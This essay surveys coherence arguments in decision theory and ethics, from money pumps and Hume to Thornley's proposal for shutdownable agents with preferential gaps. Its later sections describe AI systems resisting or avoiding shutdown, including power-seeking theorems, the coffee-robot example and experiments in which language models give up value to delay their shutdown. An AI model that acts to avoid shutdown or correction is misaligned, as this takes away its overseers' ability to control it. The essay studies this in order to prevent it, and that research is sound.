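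Whichever side is right, the program that wants to poison the town still passes the coherence test. A rule about which outcomes count as different might forbid it to distinguish between two identical glasses of water. But any such rule would count clean water and poisoned water as different, and it wouldn't determine which one the program should prefer.

One could also restrict outcomes to states of the world at a single moment, ignoring how they came about. The tea drinker then ends up with the same drink and three fewer pennies, so her trades count as a cycle again. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about such snapshots, and they leave out some things that people care about, such as the fair toss in Machina's example. Training may supply a reason, because a process that scores only results will tend to penalise systems that go round in circles. But this argument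 depends on how systems are trained, so the axioms are not enough by themselves.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggests another way to tell the robot from an agent with goals, which is to look for the shortest computer program that predicts what a system will do. For the robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough. A program that treated the robot as a maximiser would be no more accurate, and it would be longer because it would have to model the world and work out the consequences of every possible movement before selecting the twitch. By contrast, most people best predict a chess program by asking what they would do if they wanted to win. Fernandez says that a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it.

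Shah objected that this covers too much. Many people understand their laptop best by supposing that it is trying to do something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to a definition that depends on what the observer knows, but it seems weaker against the version about the shortest program, since an engineer could presumably predict a laptop's behavior without attributing aims to it.

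### Conflicts inside the agent

Grace answered Shah in 2021 by looking at what goes on inside the agent. An agent whose actual preferences conflict is incoherent, even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, so they behave identically from the outside, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter at some point and drive off.

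Her example of a program is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 instead of $5 and can't go to the morning classes. Suppose the assistant wants its owner to have a good membership and also wants to save money, but weighs these differently from one offer to the next. It is then wasting money that it wants to save, which gives it a reason to change. An observer could say that the assistant simply likes to accept offers, and some other agent could have wanted exactly this series of deals, but that doesn't remove this assistant's reason to change.

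Grace also argues that coherence pressure can matter without making any behaviour impossible. If it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, we can still use it to predict what agents will do.

This reply requires us to know what counts as a preference inside a machine, which Grace admits isn't entirely clear. She suggests that it depends on something like whether a part of the system tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That test still relies on behaviour, although on much more of it than a single series of purchases. The makers of the gym assistant could learn a lot by testing it with other offers, but in principle some utility function over complete histories would fit all of those results as well.

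If an agent has conflicting preferences and removes the conflict, Grace guesses that it will resemble the agent it was before, with less waste. Her example is an agent that doesn't mind whether it trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. After reform, it is more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. She also doubts that many agents would turn into anything like Shah's twitching robot, because AI systems with anything like preferences will probably begin by caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

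Less waste would make such agents more effective. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company with three chief executives who take turns. One week the company tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its main business. Any one of them would get further alone. She therefore expects coherence pressure, whether from the agent itself, its makers or its competitors, to push agents to pursue goals more forcefully, and so to increase risk at least weakly.

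This guess seems plausible for the balls, where the agent can settle on a price in the middle, but a cycle has no middle. Most of the water programs with cycles had two good preferences out of three, and after a random repair, a third of these ranked poisoning the water first. Each of them kept two of its three original preferences, so in one sense it resembled the original program. Grace herself doubts that there is a well-defined right way to correct incoherent preferences, and thinks the outcome will depend on how the agent works.

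Not every odd preference will come under pressure. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days may be perfectly coherent, since a red ball on a Tuesday can be a different thing to it. Grace sees no obvious internal pressure on the agent to change. Its owner might well want to change it, because on Tuesdays it could be giving up fifteen of his blue balls for a red one that he values at ten.

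### What most coherent agents have in common

Agents that want very different things may still have reason to act alike. The AI researcher Alex Turner showed this with the same kind of relabelling that turned the good water program into the harmful one. He takes a coherent ranking and every ranking we can get by swapping its outcomes, and asks how many of them favour a given action.

Suppose the water program can let its operators switch it off, or it can stay on and then clean the water, leave it alone or poison it. Being switched off counts as a separate outcome, so there are four outcomes and 24 strict rankings of them. Being switched off comes first in six of these rankings. In the other 18, the program can get its first choice only by staying on, so three quarters of these coherent programs would avoid being switched off. Of those, a third most want to clean the water, a third to leave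 it alone and a third to poison it.

Turner had already proved theorems about larger cases of this sort. In certain settings, most utility functions give an agent reason to stay active and keep its options open, roughly because that leaves more outcomes within its reach. Since every coherent ranking of gambles corresponds to a utility function, the same is true of most coherent rankings. In those settings, an agent's coherence is therefore some evidence about what it will do, even if we know nothing about its goal.

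This is compatible with Shah's argument, because the result depends on what the agent's preferences are about. Turner found no such tendency for preferences over complete histories of actions and observations, the kind Shah used. Suppose an agent twice presses either a left or a right button. Two of the four possible histories begin with left, so exactly half of all strict rankings put one of those two first, and knowing that the agent is coherent doesn't help us predict which button it will press. This remains true even if pressing left the first time disconnects both buttons, because the agent may still care which dead button it presses next.

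The theorems are also limited to agents that choose optimally, and some apply only to agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present. "Most" again refers to a count of rankings, and people who train AI systems don't pick rankings at random. If trainers produced only water programs that rank being switched off above everything else, none would resist it, and all would be coherent. Turner accepts that the objectives people provide may not be typical in his sense, but he thinks this matters little because the theorems still reveal a lot about the underlying pressures.

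## Could a fully coherent agent still want terrible things?

A program that prefers poisoning a town to anything else can satisfy every axiom. Philosophers have long argued about whether a person could also want something terrible without making any mistake in reasoning. David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), held that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger would not be contrary to reason.

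Hume thought that passions, his word for desires and emotions, can't conflict with reason, because they don't represent the world as beliefs do and so can't be false. He wrote that his anger no more refers to anything else than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads them to choose means that won't work, but in both cases he blamed the belief. If someone convinces him that a fruit tastes bad, he stops wanting it, just as the diner stopped ordering oysters.

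Taken literally, Hume's standard is more lenient than the axioms. The tea drinker's preferences are circular, but she has no false belief about tea, coffee or cocoa, so it isn't clear that Hume could call them unreasonable. The money pump at least gives her a reason to object to them based only on her own wishes, since she wanted to keep her pennies. A man who consistently ranks his finger above the world has no such reason to object to his preferences.

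The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), imagined an ideally coherent version of the emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, his plans fit together, and he accepts everything that follows from his aim. Gibbard used him against Christine Korsgaard's claim that consistency commits every agent to morality, which is false if such a Caligula is possible.

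Sharon Street goes further in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), where she discusses a group of "ideally coherent eccentrics". She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on the facts and the values they start from. A coherent Caligula would therefore have reason to torture people, and Street accepts this. What matters to the rest of us is also contingent, because we could have started from other values. Caligula's victims still have reasons to stop him, and they can act on those reasons without convincing him that he has made a mistake.

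Other philosophers are more certain that Caligula has no reason to torture anyone than they are of Street's theory, so they treat the example as evidence against the theory.

### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) looked for a desire that most people would find irrational even though it rests on no false belief. He imagined a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that the names of days are only a convention.

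Parfit argues that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason, and that the day of the week is not a reason. If he is right, Hume was wrong to think that only false beliefs make a desire unreasonable. Parfit does not object to odd desires as such. He thinks wanting there to be parsley on the moon, Thomas Nagel's example, is an excellent whim. He also accepts that someone could sensibly choose the worse pain as a penance or to toughen himself, but the man with the Tuesday operation has no such reason.

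A follower of Hume will say that the day does give the man a reason. On this view, a fact gives someone a reason only through what he cares about, and this man cares which day it is. Street instead replies that the man looks irrational only until we imagine him in detail, and she distinguishes two ways of doing so.

On Tuesdays, Parfit's man minds pain as much as anyone. On Monday he arranges to be in agony the next day, and on Tuesday he would do almost anything to escape it, as though two people with opposed aims shared a body. Street imagines a different man, Indy, who doesn't mind Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Each Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, like a monk distancing himself from the heat of burning coals. It then seems sensible for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

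Richard Chappell's post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy isn't a fair test, because his Tuesday pains aren't as bad as other pains. Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would cause intense suffering, if necessary by making Indy believe it was Wednesday so that his detachment couldn't help. The Wednesday session would cause only moderate suffering. If Indy picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man.

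Chappell is right that Indy is too easy a case. But his verdict on a man who picks the Tuesday session rests on an intuition that Street could presumably reject. The man may have perfectly coherent preferences, with a utility function that counts pain on every day except Tuesday, and if he is irrational, his irrationality won't make him lose anything he cares about.

Parfit argued more generally in *On What Matters* that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, that theories basing all reasons on the agent's desires can't account for this, and that those theories are therefore false. David Sobel's *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011) accepts the first premise and disputes the second. One way to dispute it is to say that the desires a person will have during the agony give them reasons now.

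Even if Parfit is completely right, many harmful goals could still be rational. The Tuesday case concerns a man's own pain. Parfit says that having no concern for other people at all is deplorable but may not be irrational.

### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith gave a more hopeful answer in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He proposed that an action is desirable for you if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. Being fully rational means knowing the relevant facts and having deliberated well. Part of deliberating well is what he calls systematic justification, which means looking for general desires that explain and support your particular ones. A woman who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a man she met on a train might find that she has a general desire to help people in need. That gives her a reason to want to help people she hasn't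 met. Smith claims that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation.

Smith argues for this partly from the way people talk. When two people disagree about whether there is a reason to keep a promise, they think they are contradicting each other. If "a reason" just meant "a reason given my desires", both could be right. Smith concludes that people who make claims about reasons presuppose that rational people would agree. He also points out that argument has helped to settle some bitter moral disputes, such as those over slavery and women's rights.

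But people may presuppose an agreement that they would never reach. Smith accepts that there would then be no reasons of the kind he describes, so such reasons exist only if systematic justification leads people to the same desires whatever they wanted at first. His critics deny that it does. Suppose Caligula begins with separate desires to hurt senators, soldiers and his sister. A general desire for people to suffer would unify these well, and it would give him a reason to want strangers to suffer too. The history of moral progress is weak evidence against the critics, because the people who changed their minds about slavery were humans who already had some sympathy for others.

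In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith also defends part of Hume's position against Parfit. He argues that any reasons for desires must reduce to reasons for beliefs. He is attracted to Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that a reason to desire something is evidence that it is desirable. Evidence could then correct a desire much as it corrects a belief, but only if there is a fact about what is desirable. Street would say that this fact depends on the values you start from.

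### From my agency to yours

Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth hoped to avoid assuming anything about agents' starting values. They looked for something that every agent must value simply because it acts, and argued that anyone who values it in himself must also respect it in others. Walden describes Kantians such as Korsgaard and Humeans such as Street as disagreeing about whether practical reasoning by itself commits people to anything substantive.

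In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons, which they get from some conception of who they are, such as a parent, a doctor or a citizen. They can give up any one of these roles, but they need some role because they are reflective beings who can't act without reasons. Korsgaard calls this reflective nature their humanity. She argues that if they value anything, they must also value their humanity, because everything else they value depends on it.

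So far, her argument covers only valuing one's own humanity. To extend it to other people's humanity, she argues that reasons are public in the way that the meanings of words are. If someone shouts your name in the street, you can't carry on as before, because you hear a call and not just noise. In the same way, she says, if you are tormenting a stranger and he asks you to stop, he gives you a reason, and you would have to stop understanding him to hear only noise.

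Critics reject this step more than any other. Caligula understands his victim's suffering, and enjoys the torture more because he does. He can know that the man has a reason to want the torture to stop without treating that as a reason to stop it himself. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar difficulty with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard replied that if the Mafioso kept asking why his code mattered, he would trace its importance back to his own humanity, and from there to everyone else's. But the move from his own humanity to everyone else's relies on the same disputed step.

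Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) has fewer psychological assumptions. An agent who does anything for a purpose must, he says, accept the following claims in turn:

1. My purpose is good, at least to me.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I must have them.
3. Other people therefore ought not to take them from me, which is to say that I have a right to them.
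4. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent with purposes has the same right.

If this argument works, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he tortures someone. The weak point is the third claim. A chess player needs her queen to win and will defend it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Caligula can likewise fight for the freedom he needs while expecting his victims to fight for theirs. Since he never claims a right to his freedom, consistency doesn't require him to grant them a right to theirs. Gewirth's defenders reply that an agent can't treat something as necessary without demanding that others leave it alone. That may be true of most people, but it seems to describe how they feel about their needs, and it is hard to find a contradiction in someone who feels differently.

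### Three demands, and what it costs to fail them

Much of this dispute is about what "coherence" requires. The axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another. Smith also wants desires to support one another under general principles, and Korsgaard wants people's values to survive their reflection on them.

An agent can meet one of these demands and fail another. The woman who preferred whichever flat was better on two points out of three followed one general principle, but it made her preferences cyclic. Many people keep their preferences in Allais's gambles after thinking them over, even though those preferences violate independence. A heavy drinker may make choices that fit a utility function exactly and still wish he wanted something else.

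A money pump can catch only agents that violate the axioms. Suppose an agent has a fixed utility function u and trades its way from x₀ to x₁ and so on up to xₙ, accepting only trades that don't lower its utility. Then

u(x₀) ≤ u(x₁) ≤ … ≤ u(xₙ),

so it can't end with something worse, by its own preferences, than what it had at the start. This is true whether or not any principle justifies u, and whether or not the agent would be proud of it.

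Parfit describes another man who gives generously to people less than a mile from his home and hardly cares about anyone further away. Parfit thinks this is irrational, because one mile is an arbitrary place to draw a line. Suppose the man's money could rescue either one person from a flood half a mile away or ten people from a flood a mile and a quarter away. He rescues the one, and nine more people die than if he had rescued the ten. But he has got what he wanted, and no trader can exploit his one-mile cutoff.

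Some arbitrary lines do cost money. A third man in *Reasons and Persons* cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after them. He would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months than two weeks of pain in 11 months, because 3 × ½ = 1.5 is less than 2. Two months later, both ordeals are less than a year away, so he prefers the shorter one. If he pays £10 today to switch to the longer ordeal and £10 in two months to switch back, he has lost £20 for nothing, because his preferences reversed as time passed. The man with the mile draws an equally arbitrary line, but it doesn't move, so he doesn't lose money this way.

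A sensible person may not need general principles. As *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) recounts, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered utilitarianism and rational egoism each coherent, but he found no higher principle to decide between them and concluded that practical reason as a whole was incoherent. That is a serious failure for a theory that aims to cover everything, but a person in Sidgwick's position could still decide case by case, and a trader could not exploit him if his decisions fitted some ranking. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, argue that it is sometimes appropriate to leave inconsistent desires unresolved. For example, a woman may want a job for herself and also want her friend to get it, and she can choose sensibly without giving up either wish.

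An agent can lose more by failing the demand for reflective stability. The heavy drinker would pay for a pill that removed his craving, so he loses something by his own standards and has a motive to change. But that motive comes from whichever of his desires he sides with. A Caligula who sometimes felt pity and was ashamed of it would take a pill to remove the pity, which would make him more reflectively stable and more cruel.

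### Where reflection stops

Even long and careful reflection might not do better than a pill. Parfit considered a theory on which a desire gives you a reason to act if you would still have it after learning the facts and thinking clearly. He objected that someone might pass this test and still prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger. On this theory, it would be rational for that person to use a doomsday machine to avoid a scratch. A defender could reply that nobody with such a preference is thinking clearly. But if this is true by definition, the defender has already decided which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction about people, Parfit says it is hard to know whether it is true.

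The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed a related problem with how reflection ends. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, he considers someone who removes inconsistencies from her moral views until she no longer feels any urge to change them. She decides whether to stop using only the views she holds at that point. She hopes that the decent values she began with will make the result decent, but the definition of a stopping point doesn't include them. Armstrong, like Yudkowsky, thinks that such processes have many possible stopping points, and reaching one shows only that the person is satisfied with it.

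Mistakes during reflection make this worse. Armstrong's example is a person who values both the preservation of human cultures and individual freedom, and has to balance them in one hard case after another. If she drops one of these values, her decisions become easier, and her remaining values are unlikely to bring it back. If each round of reflection carried a 1 per cent chance of such a slip, the chance that she still had both values after 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but any constant risk will eventually make a loss likely if lost values never return.

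A reader of Armstrong's post objected that dropping a value doesn't make a morality more consistent with the original one, and that good reflection should redescribe old values rather than delete them. This standard is reasonable, but it compares the result with the starting point, which consistency alone doesn't require. Armstrong's own remedies also add requirements beyond consistency, such as specifying the right values in advance or limiting how far the process moves from its starting point. He had also suggested requiring the final values to be about as complex as human ones, which would rule out a morality that had become too simple but could still allow cruel values.

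## Must an agent rank every pair of options to avoid exploitation?

The tea drinker and Mr. S. got into trouble because their preferences contradicted one another. An agent can also violate the axioms by having too few preferences, since completeness requires it to rank every pair of options. Some researchers hope to use such gaps to build AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down, and so have no reason to resist. This plan could fail if agents lose something by leaving options unranked, because coherence pressure may then make capable agents fill in the missing preferences.

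Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but rules out preferential gaps. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to either option. If a woman is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make her prefer it. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg, because she has a preferential gap between them.

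### A pump for an agent with a gap

Suppose the woman owns the egg and $100. Call this A, the egg alone A-minus, and the album B. She prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. A trader offers her the album for the egg and the $100, and then the egg alone for the album. She has no preference against either swap, so she may accept both. She would then have A-minus, although she could have kept A. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

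Mr. S.'s preferences made him pay, but hers only make a loss possible. If she tosses a coin to decide on each offer, she loses the $100 with a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. In his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that removes this risk, which is that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg and the $100 for the album, she would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone.

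This is a form of resolute choice, but she only has to pick one of two options when she prefers neither, whereas Mr. S had to turn down a job he preferred in order to keep to his plan. Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent foresees the offers. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. The rule would require the agent to act against its preferences if the only alternative, Y, were worse than X. But then Y would be worse than A too, so everything the agent could get by giving up A would be worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

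Gustafsson would still object that what you choose now shouldn't depend on what you turned down earlier. Thornley (2025) replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that this hardly matters to people who build artificial agents. Thornley argues that they only need to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that it obviously can.

### What the theorems prove

In his 2023 post, Thornley argued against a claim he had found in many papers and posts on AI risk. The claim is that theorems show an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none.

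He went through the theorems that these writers cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must rank every pair of options to avoid exploitation. Under the theorem, a policy (a rule for acting on what one observes) avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness.

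Yudkowsky answered in the comments that a money pump could supply the missing assumption. He would swap two goods that an agent can't compare in whichever direction helped him complete a pump, and he argued that an agent with no preference between them shouldn't object. He thought that this argument, the pennies lost in a preference cycle, and the complete class theorem together gave at least one coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the agent can object by following his rule.

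He also pointed out that the lost pennies are an argument only against cyclic preferences, and an agent can violate transitivity without a cycle. For example, it can prefer A to B and B to C without ranking A against C. Another reader tried to extract money from such an agent by letting it choose between A and C. If it picks C, the trader sells it B for a penny and then A for another penny, so it ends up with A and two pennies fewer. But an agent that foresees these offers knows that choosing C means getting A minus two pennies, so it will choose A at the start.

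Yudkowsky objected that a rock also can't lose by its own preferences, because it has none. He asked for an example of something powerful that has gaps in its preferences and isn't dominated. One reader suggested an agent that collects apples and bananas. It prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one. If it also follows Thornley's rule, no series of swaps can leave it with a worse basket than one it gave up. This seems a good example of an agent that a trader can't exploit even though it has gaps, but it doesn't show that a powerful agent would be like this.

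### Bargaining away the gaps

The fruit collector may be safe from traders but still miss opportunities. The AI researcher John Wentworth once defended gaps in preferences with the example of an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom. He took this back four years later in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), which argues that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. We can think of an agent with gaps as a committee whose members want different things and can each veto a trade. The members may all do better by making a deal in advance.

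Suppose the fruit collector has ten apples and ten bananas, and a coin toss will decide what a trader offers it. If the coin lands heads, it can swap one apple for three bananas. If it lands tails, it can swap one banana for three apples. After the toss, either swap would give it more of one fruit and less of the other, so it has no preference. If it keeps what it has in such cases, it ends up with ten of each. If it had committed itself beforehand to accept either offer, it would have nine of one fruit and thirteen of the other, with each fruit equally likely to be the plentiful one. On average it would have

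½ × 9 + ½ × 13 = 11

of each fruit. If it judges plans by these averages, it should prefer the commitment. After making it, the agent trades as if an apple and a banana were worth about the same to it. An agent that prepared for many such offers might end up with few gaps in its behaviour, without any trader having tried to cheat it.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies that gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies, and offers supporting theorems. The basic idea is that the agent should choose among whole plans and reject any plan if it prefers another available one. The fruit collector would then reject the plan to refuse both offers, because it prefers the plan to accept both. This requires no new preferences. It could also plan to accept only the bananas, which gives it 9.5 apples and 11.5 bananas on average, or only the apples, which gives it the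 reverse. It has no preference among the three remaining plans, so it still has a gap.

But each of these plans is also what some agent with complete preferences would do. An agent that valued a banana at more than three apples would accept only the bananas, and one that valued an apple at more than three bananas would accept only the apples. An agent with any exchange rate in between would accept both. So once the collector has picked a plan, someone who watches it trade can't tell that its preferences were ever incomplete. Writers on the subject call this effect "trammelling". In a comment on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, a reader objected that Petersen's agent doesn't avoid trammelling and merely undergoes all of it at the first step.

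None of the theorems that Thornley examined derives completeness from the avoidance of losses. A gap in an agent's preferences makes a loss possible but not inevitable, and an agent that foresees the offers it will get can avoid the loss by following Thornley's rule. But an agent that refuses every trade between options it can't rank will sometimes miss gains it would have liked.

Whether the agent has completed its preferences depends partly on what "preference" means. Once the woman has swapped the egg and the $100 for the album, she will always refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. If her preferences are her dispositions to choose in her present situation, she now prefers the album. If they include what she would have chosen in other situations, they are still incomplete, because she might have taken either the egg or the album if she had never owned the $100. If a preference is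 an internal state, she may rate neither above the other and only be following a rule.

How we describe an AI system's preferences doesn't settle how it would behave. A system with no preference about when people shut it down might still resist shutdown if it made a long plan at the start that happened to include staying on, and then kept to that plan. A reader of Thornley's 2023 post remarked that an agent with one gap in its preferences hardly differs from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but said that agents can have any number of gaps, and that those with many may behave quite differently.

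### A gap between earlier and later shutdown

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. The robot could be made indifferent to when it is shut down, but a small change in the value of its work would end that indifference. Suppose it assigns a utility of 5 to being shut down tonight and also 5 to being shut down tomorrow. If tomorrow's work becomes slightly more valuable, so that the later shutdown is worth 5.01, the robot has a reason to delay its shutdown, and if the work becomes slightly less valuable, it has a reason to shut down sooner. Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, agents will rarely lack a preference about when they are shut down. Completeness is one of those assumptions, so he proposes to give it up.

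Thornley calls a possible life of an agent a trajectory, and he proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. By "preference" he means only a disposition to choose, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. Suppose an agent trained this way wants paperclips. It prefers making 100 paperclips in a day to making 50 in a day, but has no preference between making 50 in a day and making a million in a year. This gap is much wider than the woman's, because enough money would presumably make her choose the egg, but no number of paperclips makes the agent prefer a trajectory of a different length.

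In practice, agents rarely choose exactly how long they will run, but they can often change the odds of a shorter or longer run. Thornley therefore argues for a further condition, neutrality, under which the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between shorter and longer runs. He proves that the gaps in the agent's preferences, together with some other conditions, imply neutrality.

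Suppose an agent is writing a summary of a legal case. There is a 65 per cent chance that it will run for 60,000 steps and produce a summary that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance that it will run for 110,000 steps and produce one that scores 9. It could spend some of its effort on a script that changes these chances to 25 and 75 per cent, but the scores would drop to 1 and 7. The expected scores are

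- without the script: 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.10
- with the script: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50

An agent that maximises its expected score therefore writes the script. A neutral agent compares the short lives with each other and the long lives with each other. Writing the script makes both worse, so the neutral agent doesn't write it. Thornley compares this to how you might act if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment. The proposal is attractive because the reasoning is the same whether the agent wants good legal summaries or paperclips, so it is meant to work even when training has given the agent the wrong goal.

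Thornley also says that such agents would have complete preferences once deployed. His result depends on a stronger form of neutrality, in which the agent adds up how well it would do at each length and ignores how likely each length is. The two options above score 3 + 9 = 12 and 1 + 7 = 8. If every real option leaves some chance of every length, the agent can rank them all, and gaps in its preferences remain only between lives whose lengths are certain and different. It would still not be an ordinary expected utility maximiser, because it would ignore the probabilities of the different lengths.

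### Training agents not to mind

To train agents in this way, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, place an agent in the same small task many times and pay it less for choosing the same length again and again. If it scores s on a run, and m is the best score available for the length it chose, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × s/m

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of lengths available, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one on each of its first four runs. On the fifth run, a perfect score earns 0.9² = 0.81 if it chooses the longer length again and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the lengths. It earns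 most by choosing between them at random with equal probability and then doing as well as it can in the time it has.

The first tests used very simple agents that collected coins on a grid. Each grid also had a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to press it about half the time, and to collect the best coins they could reach whether or not they pressed it. But each agent had learned to handle only the grid it trained on.

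Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 unseen ones. They scored neutrality from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing the two lengths equally often). Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. The new agents also collected 74 per cent of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from overfitting to those grids.

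They also trained language models, but some of their early results depended partly on the order in which the prompts listed the options. They reran these experiments with larger models and a random order, and published the corrected results of *Towards shutdownable agents* on 7 October 2026. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task. The model had to choose when it would be shut down and, in most prompts, whether to do the better or the worse work possible in that time. On new kinds of task, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. A perfectly random chooser would have scored only about 0.90, because the researchers took eight answers to each prompt. The models still chose the better work nearly every time.

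The harder test used choices the models had not seen in training, like the one about the script. The table shows how often they gave something up to influence their shutdown. In the small-gain version, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
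| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

A fully neutral model would have scored zero throughout. Training made all four models more neutral, but on the main test each still gave something up to influence its shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. The models had learned to choose at random between definite lengths much better than they had learned the neutrality that was supposed to follow.

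There is fairly good evidence that the training taught the models something about shutdown in particular, rather than just making their answers more random. Randomness alone would push the figures towards 50 per cent, and two of the small-gain figures fell below that. The models also remained sensible in other cases. When influencing shutdown improved the work and had no downside, they did it in 95 to 100 per cent of answers. These results don't show whether a gap would survive coherence pressure, because no model had a chance to notice that the gap was making it worse off and to change its preferences.

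### Is it unnatural for an agent to accept correction?

In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues introduced a broader aim, corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers when they try to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes. Neutrality covers only part of this, because an agent that didn't mind its own shutdown might still build other agents that minded theirs. In the discussion of the corrected experiments, a defender of the proposal conceded that the gaps alone don't prevent this. He expected that simple copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

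Yudkowsky doubts that corrigibility can be added to a capable agent so easily. In *AGI Ruin* he called it "anti-natural" to reasoning about consequences. An agent that is good at reaching outcomes looks for whatever makes them more likely, and staying on helps with almost any outcome. He also reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent description of an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. Thornley's proposal responds to that difficulty by changing what the agent ranks instead of adding a rule against resisting shutdown. Whether it works for very capable agents depends on whether they would keep such unusual preferences, and experiments with small models provide little evidence about that.

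Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that seems to support the pessimists. Like Turner, they swap the values of outcomes and count the results. Suppose an agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or go on to n states it can keep returning to. For every goal that fits its training and favours shutdown, swapping the value of shutdown with that of any of those states gives a goal that favours staying on. If the agent cares enough about the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent for nine such states.

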